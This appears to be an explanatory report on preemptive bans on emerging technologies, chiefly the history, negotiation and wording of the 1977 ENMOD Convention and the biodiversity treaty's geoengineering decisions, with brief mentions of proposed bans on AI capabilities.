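# Banning a technology before it exists: the ENMOD Convention, the biodiversity treaty's geoengineering decisions, and proposed bans on AI capabilities

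## What it means to ban a technology in advance

A preemptive ban forbids a technology, or a use of it, before the technology works or is in regular use. Governments have twice adopted such rules for large-scale manipulation of the environment. In 1977 they opened for signature the ENMOD Convention, a treaty against military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques. From 2008 on, the member states of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted a series of decisions against geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate or oceans to counter global warming. Some researchers and campaigners now propose similar rules for AI, including a ban on superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

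*Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) reviews existing treaties as possible models for a future ban. It distinguishes reactive bans, which respond to a harm that has already happened, from anticipatory bans, which try to prevent one. Some treaties are partly both. States negotiated the nuclear weapons treaties after two atomic bombs had been dropped on Japan, but they did so to prevent further nuclear attacks. The 1996 London Protocol on dumping at sea is more purely anticipatory because it lists the few substances that ships may dump and forbids dumping anything else, including substances whose effects on the sea are not yet known.

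A ban can apply at four points. A ban on use forbids employing a technology for a particular purpose. ENMOD is a ban on use, since it does not prohibit peaceful weather modification. A ban on deployment forbids putting the technology into operation for any purpose. Gupta and colleagues treat use and deployment under one heading, which makes little difference for weapons. The distinction matters for geoengineering because the people who want to cool the planet say their purpose is peaceful, and a ban on hostile use would not apply to them.

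A ban on development covers building the equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention covers development, production and stockpiling as well as use, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that a ban on solar geoengineering could single out the special high-altitude aircraft that geoengineering would need. A ban on research applies even earlier. Their examples are the chemical weapons regime, which prohibits research aimed at making such weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers all nuclear tests, including peaceful ones. Governments can also restrict research by refusing to fund it, as successive US governments since the 1990s have done by denying federal money to research on human cloning.

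Many regimes that ban a technology let legitimate science continue through a research exception, a clause that allows some research under the ban. These exceptions usually come with conditions. Under the whaling convention, for instance, scientists need a special permit, and the government that issues it must report it to the International Whaling Commission. The difficulty is telling research from use of the banned technology. A geoengineering experiment large enough to show how a method changes rainfall over a continent, for example, would have to change that rainfall. A 2012 study for the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity warned that for some kinds of geoengineering, a large experiment and deployment are hard to tell apart.

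Many bans also apply only above a threshold of size, duration, severity or quantity. A threshold can be a number, but the two environmental agreements mostly use descriptive words instead. ENMOD applies to techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, and the CBD's working definition of geoengineering refers to interventions "on a large scale".

A moratorium is a ban meant to last until stated conditions are met. Some moratoria end, as in the 1970s, when biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger, then resumed the work under tighter laboratory rules. Others are harder to lift. Governments reaffirmed an earlier CBD moratorium in 2006 despite considerable pressure to drop it. In the view of ETC Group (2010), a campaign organisation, much of that moratorium's strength came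 from the negotiators' knowledge that a moratorium, once in place, would not easily be removed.

### Treaties, decisions and consensus

ENMOD is a treaty, so the states that join it are legally bound to obey it. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) is also a treaty, and nearly every state has joined it, though the United States has not. Its text contains no rule on geoengineering. The CBD's rules on the subject are in decisions of its Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting at which member states decide how to carry out the treaty. According to the CBD's 2012 study, COP decisions are not binding unless the treaty provides for it, but parties usually implement them anyway because they regard the matters decided as a practical necessity.

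The CBD's 2010 decision on geoengineering shows how weakly such a text can bind governments. In *Geoengineering faces ban*, a news report from the week after the meeting, Tollefson called the decision a moratorium and noted that it was not legally binding. Its central passage, paragraph 8(w), comes under an opening line that only "invites" governments to consider guidance, according to their national circumstances and priorities (reproduced on the Convention on Biological Diversity's page *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*).

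The distinction between binding and non-binding has become less clear since July 2025, when the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations regarding climate change. The court described two ways a COP decision can have legal effect. The treaty may give the decision force, as the Paris Agreement does when it requires states to explain their climate plans in accordance with COP decisions. The decision may also express the parties' "agreement in substance" about what the treaty means, in which case anyone interpreting the treaty must take it into account.

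In Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025), Sebastián Rioseco and Tejas Rao note that the court gave no test for recognising such an agreement and reasoned only from the climate COPs. A month after the opinion, a resolution by the jurists of the Institute of International Law, *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025), left the legal effects of COP decisions to case-by-case judgment. It is therefore unclear whether the CBD's geoengineering decisions could bind anyone by the second route. Their invitation to consider guidance does not look much like an agreed interpretation of the treaty.

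How states adopt these texts affects what the texts contain. Most COPs have no voting procedure and work by consensus, so a decision passes when no state objects. Rioseco and Rao describe how states let through decisions they do not fully accept, to avoid holding up the rest of the negotiations, and record their disagreement during the meeting or afterwards.

Suppose one delegation wants to stop all outdoor experiments and another wants to protect its scientists. A limit of ten square kilometres would be a defeat for at least one of them, and either could block it. Both can accept an exception for "small scale" studies, the phrase in the 2010 decision, because each can interpret it in its own way. The conditions of negotiation probably add to the vagueness. ETC Group described CBD wording as the product of long and usually late-night bargaining, mostly among people who are not native speakers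 of any of the six UN languages.

Drafters may also choose general words on purpose, so that states can adapt a rule to unforeseen circumstances. Gupta and colleagues cite ENMOD, whose scope depends on what "severe" or "peaceful purposes" means in a given case, which leaves considerable room for later political dispute. They doubt that general wording would suit a subject as contested as solar geoengineering. If courts begin to treat COP decisions as evidence of what treaties mean, Rioseco and Rao expect negotiators to argue longer over every word, which may make compromises on general wording harder to reach.

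### The technologies

Each of the older bans covered at least one method that people had already tried, along with others that were still theoretical.

Cloud seeding is the oldest of these technologies. Some clouds contain water droplets that stay liquid below freezing point. An aircraft or a burner on the ground releases fine particles, usually silver iodide, into the cloud. Ice crystals form on the particles and grow until they fall as snow or rain. American researchers first seeded a cloud in 1946, using dry ice, three decades before ENMOD opened for signature. The effect of seeding is hard to measure because nobody can know what the same cloud would have done without it. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that people often treat weather modification, which includes cloud seeding, as distinct from geoengineering because it works over much shorter periods. ENMOD's negotiators also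 had in mind things that no state could do, such as setting off earthquakes.

Ocean fertilization means adding nutrients such as iron to seawater. In parts of the ocean, plankton grow slowly for lack of iron, and a ship that spreads iron powder there can set off a bloom. The plankton take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and when they die, some of the carbon sinks with them. The method counts as a climate intervention only if enough of that carbon stays down long enough. Scientists had already run experiments at sea when the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity took their first decision on the subject in 2008. The convention's 2012 study used ocean fertilization as its example of a geoengineering method that had been tested outside the laboratory.

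Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In its most widely discussed form, aircraft would spray reflective particles, most likely sulphur compounds, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Large volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet in much the same way. According to Lazard, climate models indicate that spraying on a planetary scale could begin to lower the average global temperature within months. The cooling would be uneven, and rainfall would change too, though for some regions models differ on whether it would increase or decrease. The particles also fall out of the air, so the spraying would have to continue, perhaps for generations.

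Reflecting sunlight was still theoretical when the CBD's members extended their moratorium to all geoengineering in 2010. The 2012 study described most ways of doing it as largely theoretical, and Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet developed or deployed any of them.

### Acting before the facts are in

A problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) shows both the main reason to regulate so early and the main difficulty in doing it. While a technology is young, society can still control it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have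 been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but industries and whole patterns of life depended on the car.

A preemptive ban controls a technology while control is still easy, but before its effects are well understood. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. This advice does not settle whether to ban, because a ban closes off an option, but so can a technology once an economy depends on it. A moratorium looks like the natural compromise, if someone can lift it when the evidence changes.

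Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. In 1977 cloud seeding was an old technique but a fairly new weapon, so whether ENMOD came early or late depends on whether one counts from the technique's origin or from its use as a weapon.

The dilemma also has exceptions. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, governments have often managed new technologies well when the harm came through a familiar route, such as a known pollutant. Risks from research itself can be easier to control than risks from finished products, because public agencies fund much of the research and the researchers form small, close-knit groups.

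The article argues that bans are less likely to work for technologies that are hard to define, such as climate engineering and AI. Each term covers many activities with different dangers. A rule based on the term may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and small technical changes can be enough to escape it. For example, advances in cloning research have easily got around clumsy attempts at a ban.

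The usual justification for acting on incomplete knowledge is the precautionary approach. Governments gave it its standard wording in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). States are to apply the approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

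Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is not an excuse for delaying action against a serious threat. The principle does not require a ban or specify how probable or how large a danger must be before states should act. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated it as a guide to interpreting other rules. It can also support opposite conclusions. The CBD's members invoked it in 2010 against geoengineering, whose side effects nobody understood well. A supporter of geoengineering research could reply that global warming is itself a threat of serious and irreversible damage, and that uncertainty is no reason to delay looking for ways to limit it.

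For each ban, this report therefore describes who wanted it and what worried them, what the wording covers and above what threshold, and what it exempts, particularly research. It also describes who checks whether states and companies comply, and what those states and companies did after the ban. The effect of a ban on their behavior is the hardest part to establish, because a technology that nobody used after a ban might have gone unused without one.

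## The ENMOD Convention: how it was negotiated and what it forbids

The ENMOD Convention grew out of an American attempt to use rain as a weapon in the Vietnam War. From 1966 to 1972, US aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia in a secret programme called Operation Popeye. Its main target was the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to move soldiers and supplies to the south. *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, a secret summary of policy options from August 1974, explains that the extra rain was meant to soften road surfaces, cause landslides and wash out river crossings. The monsoon already did this at its height, and the seeding was supposed to make that period last longer.

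The Pentagon told a closed Senate hearing in March 1974 that aircraft from a base in Thailand had flown 2,602 cloud-seeding missions, beginning in March 1967, according to the Ann Arbor District Library's *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, a press report of the time. The Carnegie Council's *environmental war* puts the cost at $21.6 million and cites a Pentagon estimate that rainfall was in some cases 30 per cent above average. That estimate does not show how much of the rain came from seeding. Guhin thought the programme had apparently had some effect on the primitive roads, but called the results "limited and unquantifiable".

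The rainmaking programme became public gradually. In April 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators that "we have never engaged in that type of activity" over North Vietnam. Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* remarks that the country was small enough for aircraft to change its rainfall without flying over it. At about the same time, antiwar researchers found a reference to rainmaking over Laos in the Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of the war. The journalist Seymour Hersh described the programme in the *New York Times* on 3 July 1972, and Laird admitted it in January 1974.

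Later in July 1972, the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it were shown to be feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The promise covered only long-term changes to climate, which nobody knew how to make on purpose. It did not cover rainmaking, which counted as weather modification. President Nixon had put off a decision on its military use two months earlier.

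Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island wanted much more. In early 1972 he and 13 other senators introduced a resolution calling for a treaty against geophysical warfare and the research behind it. A later version passed the Senate in July 1973 by 82 votes to 10. It urged the government to seek a ban on using "any environmental or geophysical modification activity as a weapon of war", and on research for that purpose, with no threshold for how severe the effects had to be. The resolution did not bind the president, but it led Nixon to order a Pentagon review, which began a long argument inside the administration over what to give up.

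### What Washington was willing to give up

*Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense*, the study that came out of the 1974 review, concluded that the U.S. military had no controlled, useful way to alter the oceans, the solid earth or the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere). Methods for modifying fog and rain were the most advanced, but the paper rated the state of the art even there as "minimal".

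An interagency group then set out three options for the United States: no restraints; a ban on military uses with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects; or a ban on every clearly hostile use, including rainmaking. According to Guhin, the second option would forbid any climate modification, significant changes to the oceans, attempts to set off earthquakes or tsunamis, steering hurricanes to cause damage, and "continuous and extended" changes to rainfall, but would still allow localized rainmaking and fog-making. The Office of the Secretary of Defense favored this option. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no restraints but could accept it. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the broad ban, which they considered the only one other countries were likely to accept.

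In August 1974 senior officials met in the White House Situation Room under Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*, Kissinger pressed the others on what the middle option would prohibit. Robert Ellsworth of the Defense Department answered earthquakes and tidal waves, and added that the United States lacked the technology for most of it. When Robert Ingersoll of the State Department insisted that earthquakes were possible, an arms control official replied that this would work only if the enemy first moved onto the fault. Kissinger concluded that the practical differences between the two bans were "really quite negligible", since neither would matter until there was a war and neither restricted research.

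In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger warned President Ford that critics of the middle option might accuse the United States of proposing to prohibit "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". He thought the military case for keeping rainmaking was weak, but recommended the option anyway, partly because a ban on small-scale rainmaking would be hard to verify. Large operations would probably be visible, but a few aircraft seeding clouds along a road might not be. Ford agreed, and in October 1974 the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* (1974) made "long-term, widespread, or severe effects" the American negotiating position. ENMOD's threshold therefore began as a way to exempt the one form of environmental warfare that the United States had practised.

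The United States never seriously offered to restrict research, despite the Senate's request. All the agencies opposed such restrictions. The U.S. Department of State's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group*, which set out what negotiators should say in the coming talks with Moscow, gave them two arguments to use if the subject arose: the same research served civil and military purposes, and nobody could practicably verify a ban on the military part.

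### The Soviet draft and the joint draft

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had agreed at their Moscow summit on 3 July 1974 to discuss the dangers of environmental warfare. The Americans expected quiet talks between the two governments. Instead, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote to the United Nations in August asking it to take up the subject, and in September the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty.

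That draft went well beyond anything Washington had in mind. It was a ban on development in the previous section's sense, since it would have forbidden states to develop, prepare to use or use scientific or technological means of influencing the environment for military purposes. It also prohibited some very old methods of war, including flooding land, draining rivers and burning vegetation, and it lacked the kind of threshold the Pentagon wanted. In *Memorandum From David Elliott of the National Security Council Staff*, Elliott and Sonnenfeldt complained to Kissinger that the Soviet text might also restrict civil activity and that it took the issue to a large forum before the two powers had explored it alone. They doubted that the Soviets could now "put the cat back into the bag".

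In December 1974 the General Assembly passed the matter to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments held three rounds of private talks in 1974 and 1975, and on 21 August 1975 each submitted the same draft to the committee. The draft followed the American design, prohibiting use but not development, and only use with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects.

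The Soviet Union gave up more of its original text, losing the ban on development and the list of low-technology methods. Its reasons for accepting this are less clear than the American reasons for wanting it, because the declassified record is American. In August 1974, Kissinger guessed that the Soviets wanted something to sign at the summit, or feared that they were behind and hoped to learn what the Americans were doing, or had found something themselves and wanted to stop others from following. He thought one of the first two was most likely. Moscow got a treaty on a subject it had brought to the United Nations and some assurance against a technically stronger rival, and it kept its own very large civil weather programme.

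The United States gave up techniques that it did not have and mostly did not expect to want. In return, it could continue its research and, as its officials understood the treaty's threshold, still modify fog and rain for tactical purposes. But it lost control of the discussion once the draft was in Geneva, where the Americans had to explain its wording in public, and some of their answers widened the ban.

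### The bargaining in Geneva

Thirty states took part in the committee's 1976 session. They set up a working group that could consider any delegation's proposed changes to the draft, and its chair rotated at each meeting (United Nations, *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament*, 1976).

The US delegate, Joseph Martin, opened by defending the draft largely as it stood. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 1662 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976), Martin argued in March that a ban on threatening to use the techniques would cause more difficulty than it was worth. He also thought it imprudent to promise cooperation on peaceful uses, since the benefits were largely unproven. The finished treaty does not ban threats, but Article III commits the parties to exchange information and, if they are able, to contribute to international cooperation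 on peaceful uses.

Other delegations obtained an expert committee to examine suspected violations, conferences to review how the treaty was working, and the Understandings, four notes on what particular articles meant. In April 1976 the British delegate asked whether the draft covered herbicides, which American aircraft had sprayed over large areas of Vietnamese forest. The internal American script of 1974 had treated herbicides as a separate arms control problem, but Martin replied that the treaty would prohibit their hostile use if the effects were widespread, long-lasting or severe. He added that upsetting the ecological balance of a region would be at least a widespread effect. States returned to that answer at a later review conference.

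The committee sent the revised text to New York in September. On 10 December 1976 the General Assembly adopted it by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Albania, Ecuador, Grenada, Kenya, Kuwait, Mexico, Panama and Zambia voted against. Thirty-four states signed the treaty in Geneva on 18 May 1977, and it entered into force in October 1978, when the twentieth government ratified it.

### Articles I to V

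Article I of the ENMOD Convention (1977) bars each party from "military or any other hostile use" of environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as the means of destroying, damaging or injuring another party. It also bars parties from helping, encouraging or inducing anyone else to do so.

Each part of that sentence narrows the ban. The use must be military or otherwise hostile, and it must do harm by means of the altered environment. A bomb that leaves a crater changes the land, but the explosion does the damage, so the treaty does not apply. The harm must also fall on another party to the treaty. Some delegations wanted to protect every state, but most thought that outsiders would then have no reason to join. Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, adds that the wording does not cover damage to a state's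 own territory or to places that belong to nobody, such as the high seas. Within these limits, the ban applies in peacetime as well as in war.

Article II defines environmental modification techniques broadly, as any technique for changing "the dynamics, composition or structure of the Earth", or of outer space, through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The Earth here includes its living things, crust, waters and atmosphere. The definition names no device or level of technology, so it covers methods that nobody has invented. This breadth is useful in a preemptive ban, but it leaves room for dispute over how simple a method can be and still count. For example, diverting a river, which armies have done since antiquity, manipulates a natural process.

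The word "deliberate" applies to the manipulation, not the harm. Vöneky concludes that a state that deliberately altered the environment for hostile purposes could break the treaty even if it had not foreseen how much damage would follow. Otherwise the rule would be much weaker, because a government using an untested technique could always claim it had not expected so much damage.

Under Article III, the treaty "shall not hinder" peaceful use, and a separate Understanding adds that the treaty does not deal with whether a given peaceful use is lawful under other rules. ENMOD needs no research exception because it does not restrict research. A state could study hurricane steering for decades and even build the equipment without breaching Article I. The treaty does not define a peaceful purpose. In Vöneky's view, a state cannot escape the ban simply by asserting that its purpose is peaceful,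 and if no peaceful explanation is plausible, the state has to prove one. This interpretation is sensible, but the treaty's text contains no such test.

Article IV requires each party to prevent violations anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, by whatever measures "it considers necessary". The convention therefore binds companies and private individuals only through national law, and each government decides what laws are needed.

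Under Article V, a state that suspects a violation can first consult the other party directly or through the United Nations. It can also ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, which the Secretary-General must do within a month. Any party may appoint an expert to the committee. The committee establishes facts but may not vote on matters of substance, and its summary must include all the views its members presented, including any disagreement over, for example, whether a drought was natural.

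The stronger route is a complaint to the Security Council, which may investigate. Parties must cooperate with any investigation. They must also assist any party that asks for help if the Council decides that a violation has harmed or is likely to harm that party. The two states that drafted the treaty are among the five that can veto the Council's decisions.

### Several hundred square kilometres, or about a season

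The first Understanding defines the three terms of the threshold, which the articles leave undefined. "Widespread" means an area "on the scale of several hundred square kilometres". "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or approximately a season. "Severe" means "serious or significant disruption or harm" to people's lives, to natural or economic resources, or to other assets. An effect needs to meet only one of these definitions.

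The numbers came from Martin, who offered nearly the same figures for area and duration in April 1976 after several delegations asked for clarification. The description of severity changed more. Martin had spoken of "very serious" disruption of the environment causing "very serious" damage to people or property. The negotiators made this criterion easier to meet by dropping "very" and adding "significant" as an alternative to "serious", but it is still the vaguest of the three.

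The Understandings are in the committee's report to the General Assembly, not in the treaty, and lawyers disagree about their status. Vöneky regards them as preparatory work, which interpreters consult as a secondary aid. Others treat them as part of the treaty's context, which would give them more weight. Turkey, which signed in 1977 but has never ratified, said that the three terms needed a clear definition and that it would interpret them itself until they had one.

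Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which governments adopted three weeks after ENMOD opened for signature, uses a very similar phrase with a very different meaning. It prohibits methods of warfare that an army intends, or could expect, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". Because the phrase uses "and", the damage must meet all three conditions. The Protocol's drafters also understood "long-term" as a decade or more, and they considered that even the destruction of the French battlefields in the First World War fell outside the rule.

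Suppose an army deliberately alters a river so that it floods 1,000 square kilometres of an enemy's farmland, and the soil recovers after two years. The flood meets ENMOD's tests of area and duration, either of which would be enough. The Protocol's rule does not cover the flood, however severe the damage, because two years is too short to meet its test of duration.

The Protocol is broader in another way. The International Committee of the Red Cross fact sheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* explains that ENMOD prohibits using the environment as a weapon, while the Protocol protects the environment from weapons of every kind. Oil that leaks from a bombed refinery could count under the Protocol, but it would not count under ENMOD because nobody set out to manipulate a natural process. The negotiators in Geneva knew that readers might confuse the two phrases,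 so they stated in the first Understanding that their definitions applied only to ENMOD.

### The objection to having a threshold

Mexico opposed the threshold on principle. A treaty that forbids only widespread, long-lasting or severe environmental warfare implies that other environmental warfare is allowed. Before 1977 no treaty dealt specifically with small-scale hostile rainmaking, but afterwards a government could cite the convention's wording to defend it. *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a history by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that attempts to clarify or delete the three threshold terms failed for lack of consensus, both in the original negotiations and at the later review conferences.

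The sponsors replied that little of importance fell below the threshold. Martin told the committee that it removed the danger of significant harm while sparing governments from enforcing a rule on what Martin called essentially trivial issues. At the General Assembly, the Dutch delegate van der Zee reported looking for hostile acts that the treaty would still permit and finding only minor ones, such as making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border.

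The two superpowers had not fully explained the threshold. Martin's argument about enforcement was genuine, since American officials had worried in private about detecting small operations. But the same officials had chosen the threshold knowing that it kept tactical rainmaking available, and they expected criticism for it. Mexico understood the draft correctly on this point. It is less clear whether the final text still allowed rainmaking, because the Understandings that the other delegations obtained do not fit easily with what the Pentagon had wanted to keep.

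### Why the list includes earthquakes

A further Understanding lists phenomena that environmental modification could cause: earthquakes, tsunamis, an upset in the ecological balance of a region, and changes in weather and climate patterns, ocean currents, the ozone layer and the ionosphere. States could not produce most of these on purpose in 1976, and several delegates said so. West Germany's delegate warned against giving the impression of science fiction. Argentina's asked for examples that would mean something to countries without advanced technology.

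The list was originally part of Article II in the joint draft. Delegations had it moved out of the treaty because they feared that it would look complete there. Martin explained that the sponsors had picked cases in which nobody would need to measure anything. An earthquake set off as a weapon, for example, would obviously exceed the threshold. The Understanding therefore treats the hostile use of any listed phenomenon as prohibited, and adds that the list is not exhaustive. Whether the treaty prohibits anything else, such as burning a forest, depends on how large, how lasting or how harmful the effects were.

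The examples also suited the sponsors. They closely resemble the list American officials compiled in 1974 to show what the United States could safely renounce. A government gave up very little by promising never to cause a tsunami. But some delegates valued the chance to act early. Mongolia's delegate said a prohibition on environmental warfare was "still—fortunately—of a preventive nature".

Sweden's delegate, Inga Thorsson, worried that readers who saw earthquakes and tsunamis mentioned first would think the treaty's threshold was higher than it was. Many later commentators did read the treaty as a ban on causing natural disasters and little else.

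### Would the treaty have forbidden Operation Popeye?

If ENMOD had been in force in 1967, and the United States, Laos and both Vietnamese states had joined, Operation Popeye would easily have met some elements of the prohibition in Article I.

Cloud seeding is an environmental modification technique because it deliberately sets off a natural process, the freezing of cloud droplets, to change the weather. Vöneky has no doubt that the treaty covers it. The use was also hostile, because its purpose was to obstruct an enemy's supply lines. Clearing fog to rescue a pilot would have been different, and American officials always meant to keep that outside any ban. The example assumes that the target was another party to the treaty, as Article I requires. The same flights against a state that had not joined would not have breached that article.

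It is harder to judge whether the cloud seeding met the treaty's threshold, because the treaty does not specify whether to count each flight or the whole campaign. A single flight seeds particular clouds, and the rain from them falls within hours over a limited area, so no mission was widespread or long-lasting by itself. But the crews flew between 400 and 500 missions a year over the same region to lengthen the rainy season. Together, the missions could well have affected more than several hundred square kilometres, and the effect was intended to last for weeks or months each year.

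Talking points prepared for US negotiators in 1974 let them call the effects of rainmaking against supply routes "transient" if the Soviets raised the subject. Yet the same talking points listed "continuous and extended precipitation modification" among the things the threshold would forbid, and gave extensive flooding as an example. The rainmaking programme ran for more than five years, so it was surely continuous, even if its floods were modest. It seems better to judge the campaign as a whole, since otherwise a state could escape the ban by dividing any operation into small enough flights.

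Lack of evidence makes it doubtful that the seeding's effects were severe. Washed-out crossings and landslides could amount to serious disruption of an economic resource, but the Americans themselves could not tell how many of them the seeding had caused. Damage is hard to prove for the same reason, since Article I requires actual destruction, damage or injury through the altered weather, and the monsoon might have ruined the same roads anyway. Seeding that had no effect would not have breached the Convention, even if the crews intended it to cause damage.

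The list of phenomena that always exceed the threshold includes changes in weather patterns, specifically including clouds and precipitation. Van der Zee insisted that the hostile use of a listed phenomenon was "always" prohibited. On that reading, Popeye would have been a violation whatever its area and duration, provided that the extra rain changed a weather pattern and did some damage. An American lawyer could have replied that a few heavier showers do not change a weather pattern. The Pentagon would have needed that argument to keep tactical rainmaking as an option, but nothing in the Understandings supports it.

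Laos or North Vietnam would also have had to discover the flights, which the United States kept secret for years. From the ground, the planes looked like ordinary aircraft in a rainy season. Either country could then have asked for the expert committee, but its members might have reported that they disagreed about the rainfall. It could also have complained to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

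## ENMOD in practice since 1978

The United States, Laos and Vietnam all joined ENMOD between 1978 and 1980, so the treaty would apply if they fought each other with cloud seeding again. Most states have not joined. ENMOD has 78 parties, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which ENMOD's drafters used as a model, had 183 in 2020. Vöneky suggests that some governments see environmental modification as science fiction, or as a concern only for technically advanced states.

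Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council are parties: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and, since 2005, China. The fifth, France, never signed, and neither did Israel, Saudi Arabia, South Africa or Mexico. Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Türkiye signed in 1977 but never ratified, so the treaty does not bind them. Of the eight states that voted against the text in 1976, only Kuwait and Panama later joined. Palestine became the newest party in December 2017, but the United States said it would not consider itself in a treaty relationship with Palestine.

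Membership matters because Article I protects only other parties. The Netherlands has promised to respect the ban towards non-parties that also respect it, but Kuwait limited its duties to parties that comply with it.

No state has made a formal complaint under ENMOD, according to *ENMOD* by Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross. No UN body has found a state in breach either. *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* (Martin and Moore, 2025) mentions one national court case, in which Colombia's Supreme Court cited the convention in 2018 as relevant to claims that the government had failed to stop deforestation in the Amazon. Colombia is not a party to the convention, and the case concerned deforestation by its own citizens rather than environmental warfare.

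Some governments have written the ban into their own rules. Uruguay made violations a war crime in 2006, and Senegal's penal code covers them. The Australian military's 2024 guide to the legal review of new weapons includes an ENMOD check.

The parties first met to review the treaty in Geneva in September 1984, and declared by consensus that they had all observed it faithfully. They disagreed about what it covered. Some delegations thought it was aimed at techniques that nobody had yet developed, while others thought it also prohibited existing ones. The final declaration simply reaffirmed support for the definition in Article II. A few states wanted to make the ban a duty owed to every state, party or not, and some wanted to change the threshold, but neither effort succeeded.

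### The burning of Kuwait's oil wells

In early 1991, as a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Iraqis set fire to hundreds of oil wells and released large amounts of oil into the Gulf. Firefighters put out the last well fire in November. Argentina later said that Iraq's actions were a clear-cut case of hostile environmental modification, or would have been if Iraq had been a party to ENMOD. At least three other states took a similar view.

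Most legal scholars disagree. As Vöneky explains, an oil well is a human-made installation, and setting it on fire destroys it without manipulating a natural process. The treaty also requires the altered environment to cause the damage, but explosives destroyed the wellheads, and the smoke came afterwards. Vöneky thinks a similar argument excludes the mere pollution of air or water.

That argument is persuasive if Iraq wanted to deny Kuwait its oil, because the smoke would then have been a by-product. The American delegate Joseph Martin told the negotiators in 1976 that the treaty did not cover the incidental effects of other weapons. The argument is less persuasive if the Iraqis lit the wells to darken the sky and hide their troops from aircraft, because changing the atmosphere would have been the purpose.

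The experts whom the Canadian government convened in 1992 to prepare for the second review conference also worried about how to prove intent. *How Much is Too Much* (Paul, 1992), an account by a physicist who took part, reports doubts that anyone could prove Iraq had meant to damage the environment rather than "impede or impoverish the victors". Paul wondered whether anyone could ever establish that a state had intended an environmental catastrophe.

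The threshold was probably the easiest part of the test to meet, because an effect needs to meet only one of three criteria (widespread, long-lasting or severe), and the smoke covered far more than several hundred square kilometres for months. The workshop concluded that the damage to the Gulf's waters was less serious than first feared, since the lighter parts of the oil evaporated quickly and currents spread the rest. The loss of the oil itself was certainly serious harm to an economic resource, but it is weaker evidence than the smoke because the fires caused it directly, not through a change in the environment.

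None of this mattered legally, because Iraq was not bound by ENMOD. Kuwait had been a party since January 1980, but Iraq had only signed, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Kuwait therefore had no claim under Article I, even if the facts fitted. It also had less need of one after April 1991, when the Security Council held Iraq liable for losses from its unlawful invasion, expressly including environmental damage. That liability did not depend on whether an oil fire manipulates a natural process.

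### Herbicides and the 1992 review conference

The fires led the second review conference, in September 1992, to discuss whether the treaty covered deliberate environmental damage by simple means. Delegations from 32 of the 55 parties attended. Paul reports that Canada had planned to propose lower thresholds and a fact-finding mechanism under the UN Secretary-General. It was also considering a proposal to collect baseline environmental data so that experts could measure later changes.

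The parties could not agree to change the threshold. The ICRC's May 2026 fact sheet still gives the 1976 definitions, and the only expert body it describes is the original consultative committee.

Even people who worked on the treaty misunderstood its threshold. Paul, who had just come from a workshop on the subject, wrote that "long-lasting" was generally understood to mean about a decade. That is the test in Additional Protocol I, whereas ENMOD's is a few months. The negotiators had tried to prevent this confusion.

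The parties did agree on herbicides. Earlier in 1992 the Dutch delegate to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva committee's successor, had argued that ENMOD already prohibited the hostile use of herbicides, citing Martin's answer to the British in April 1976, which nobody had contested. The review conference accepted this argument and confirmed in its final document that such use breaches Article I if it "upsets the ecological balance of a region" and so causes widespread, long-lasting or severe harm to another party. A United Nations draft resolution later that year noted the confirmation with satisfaction.

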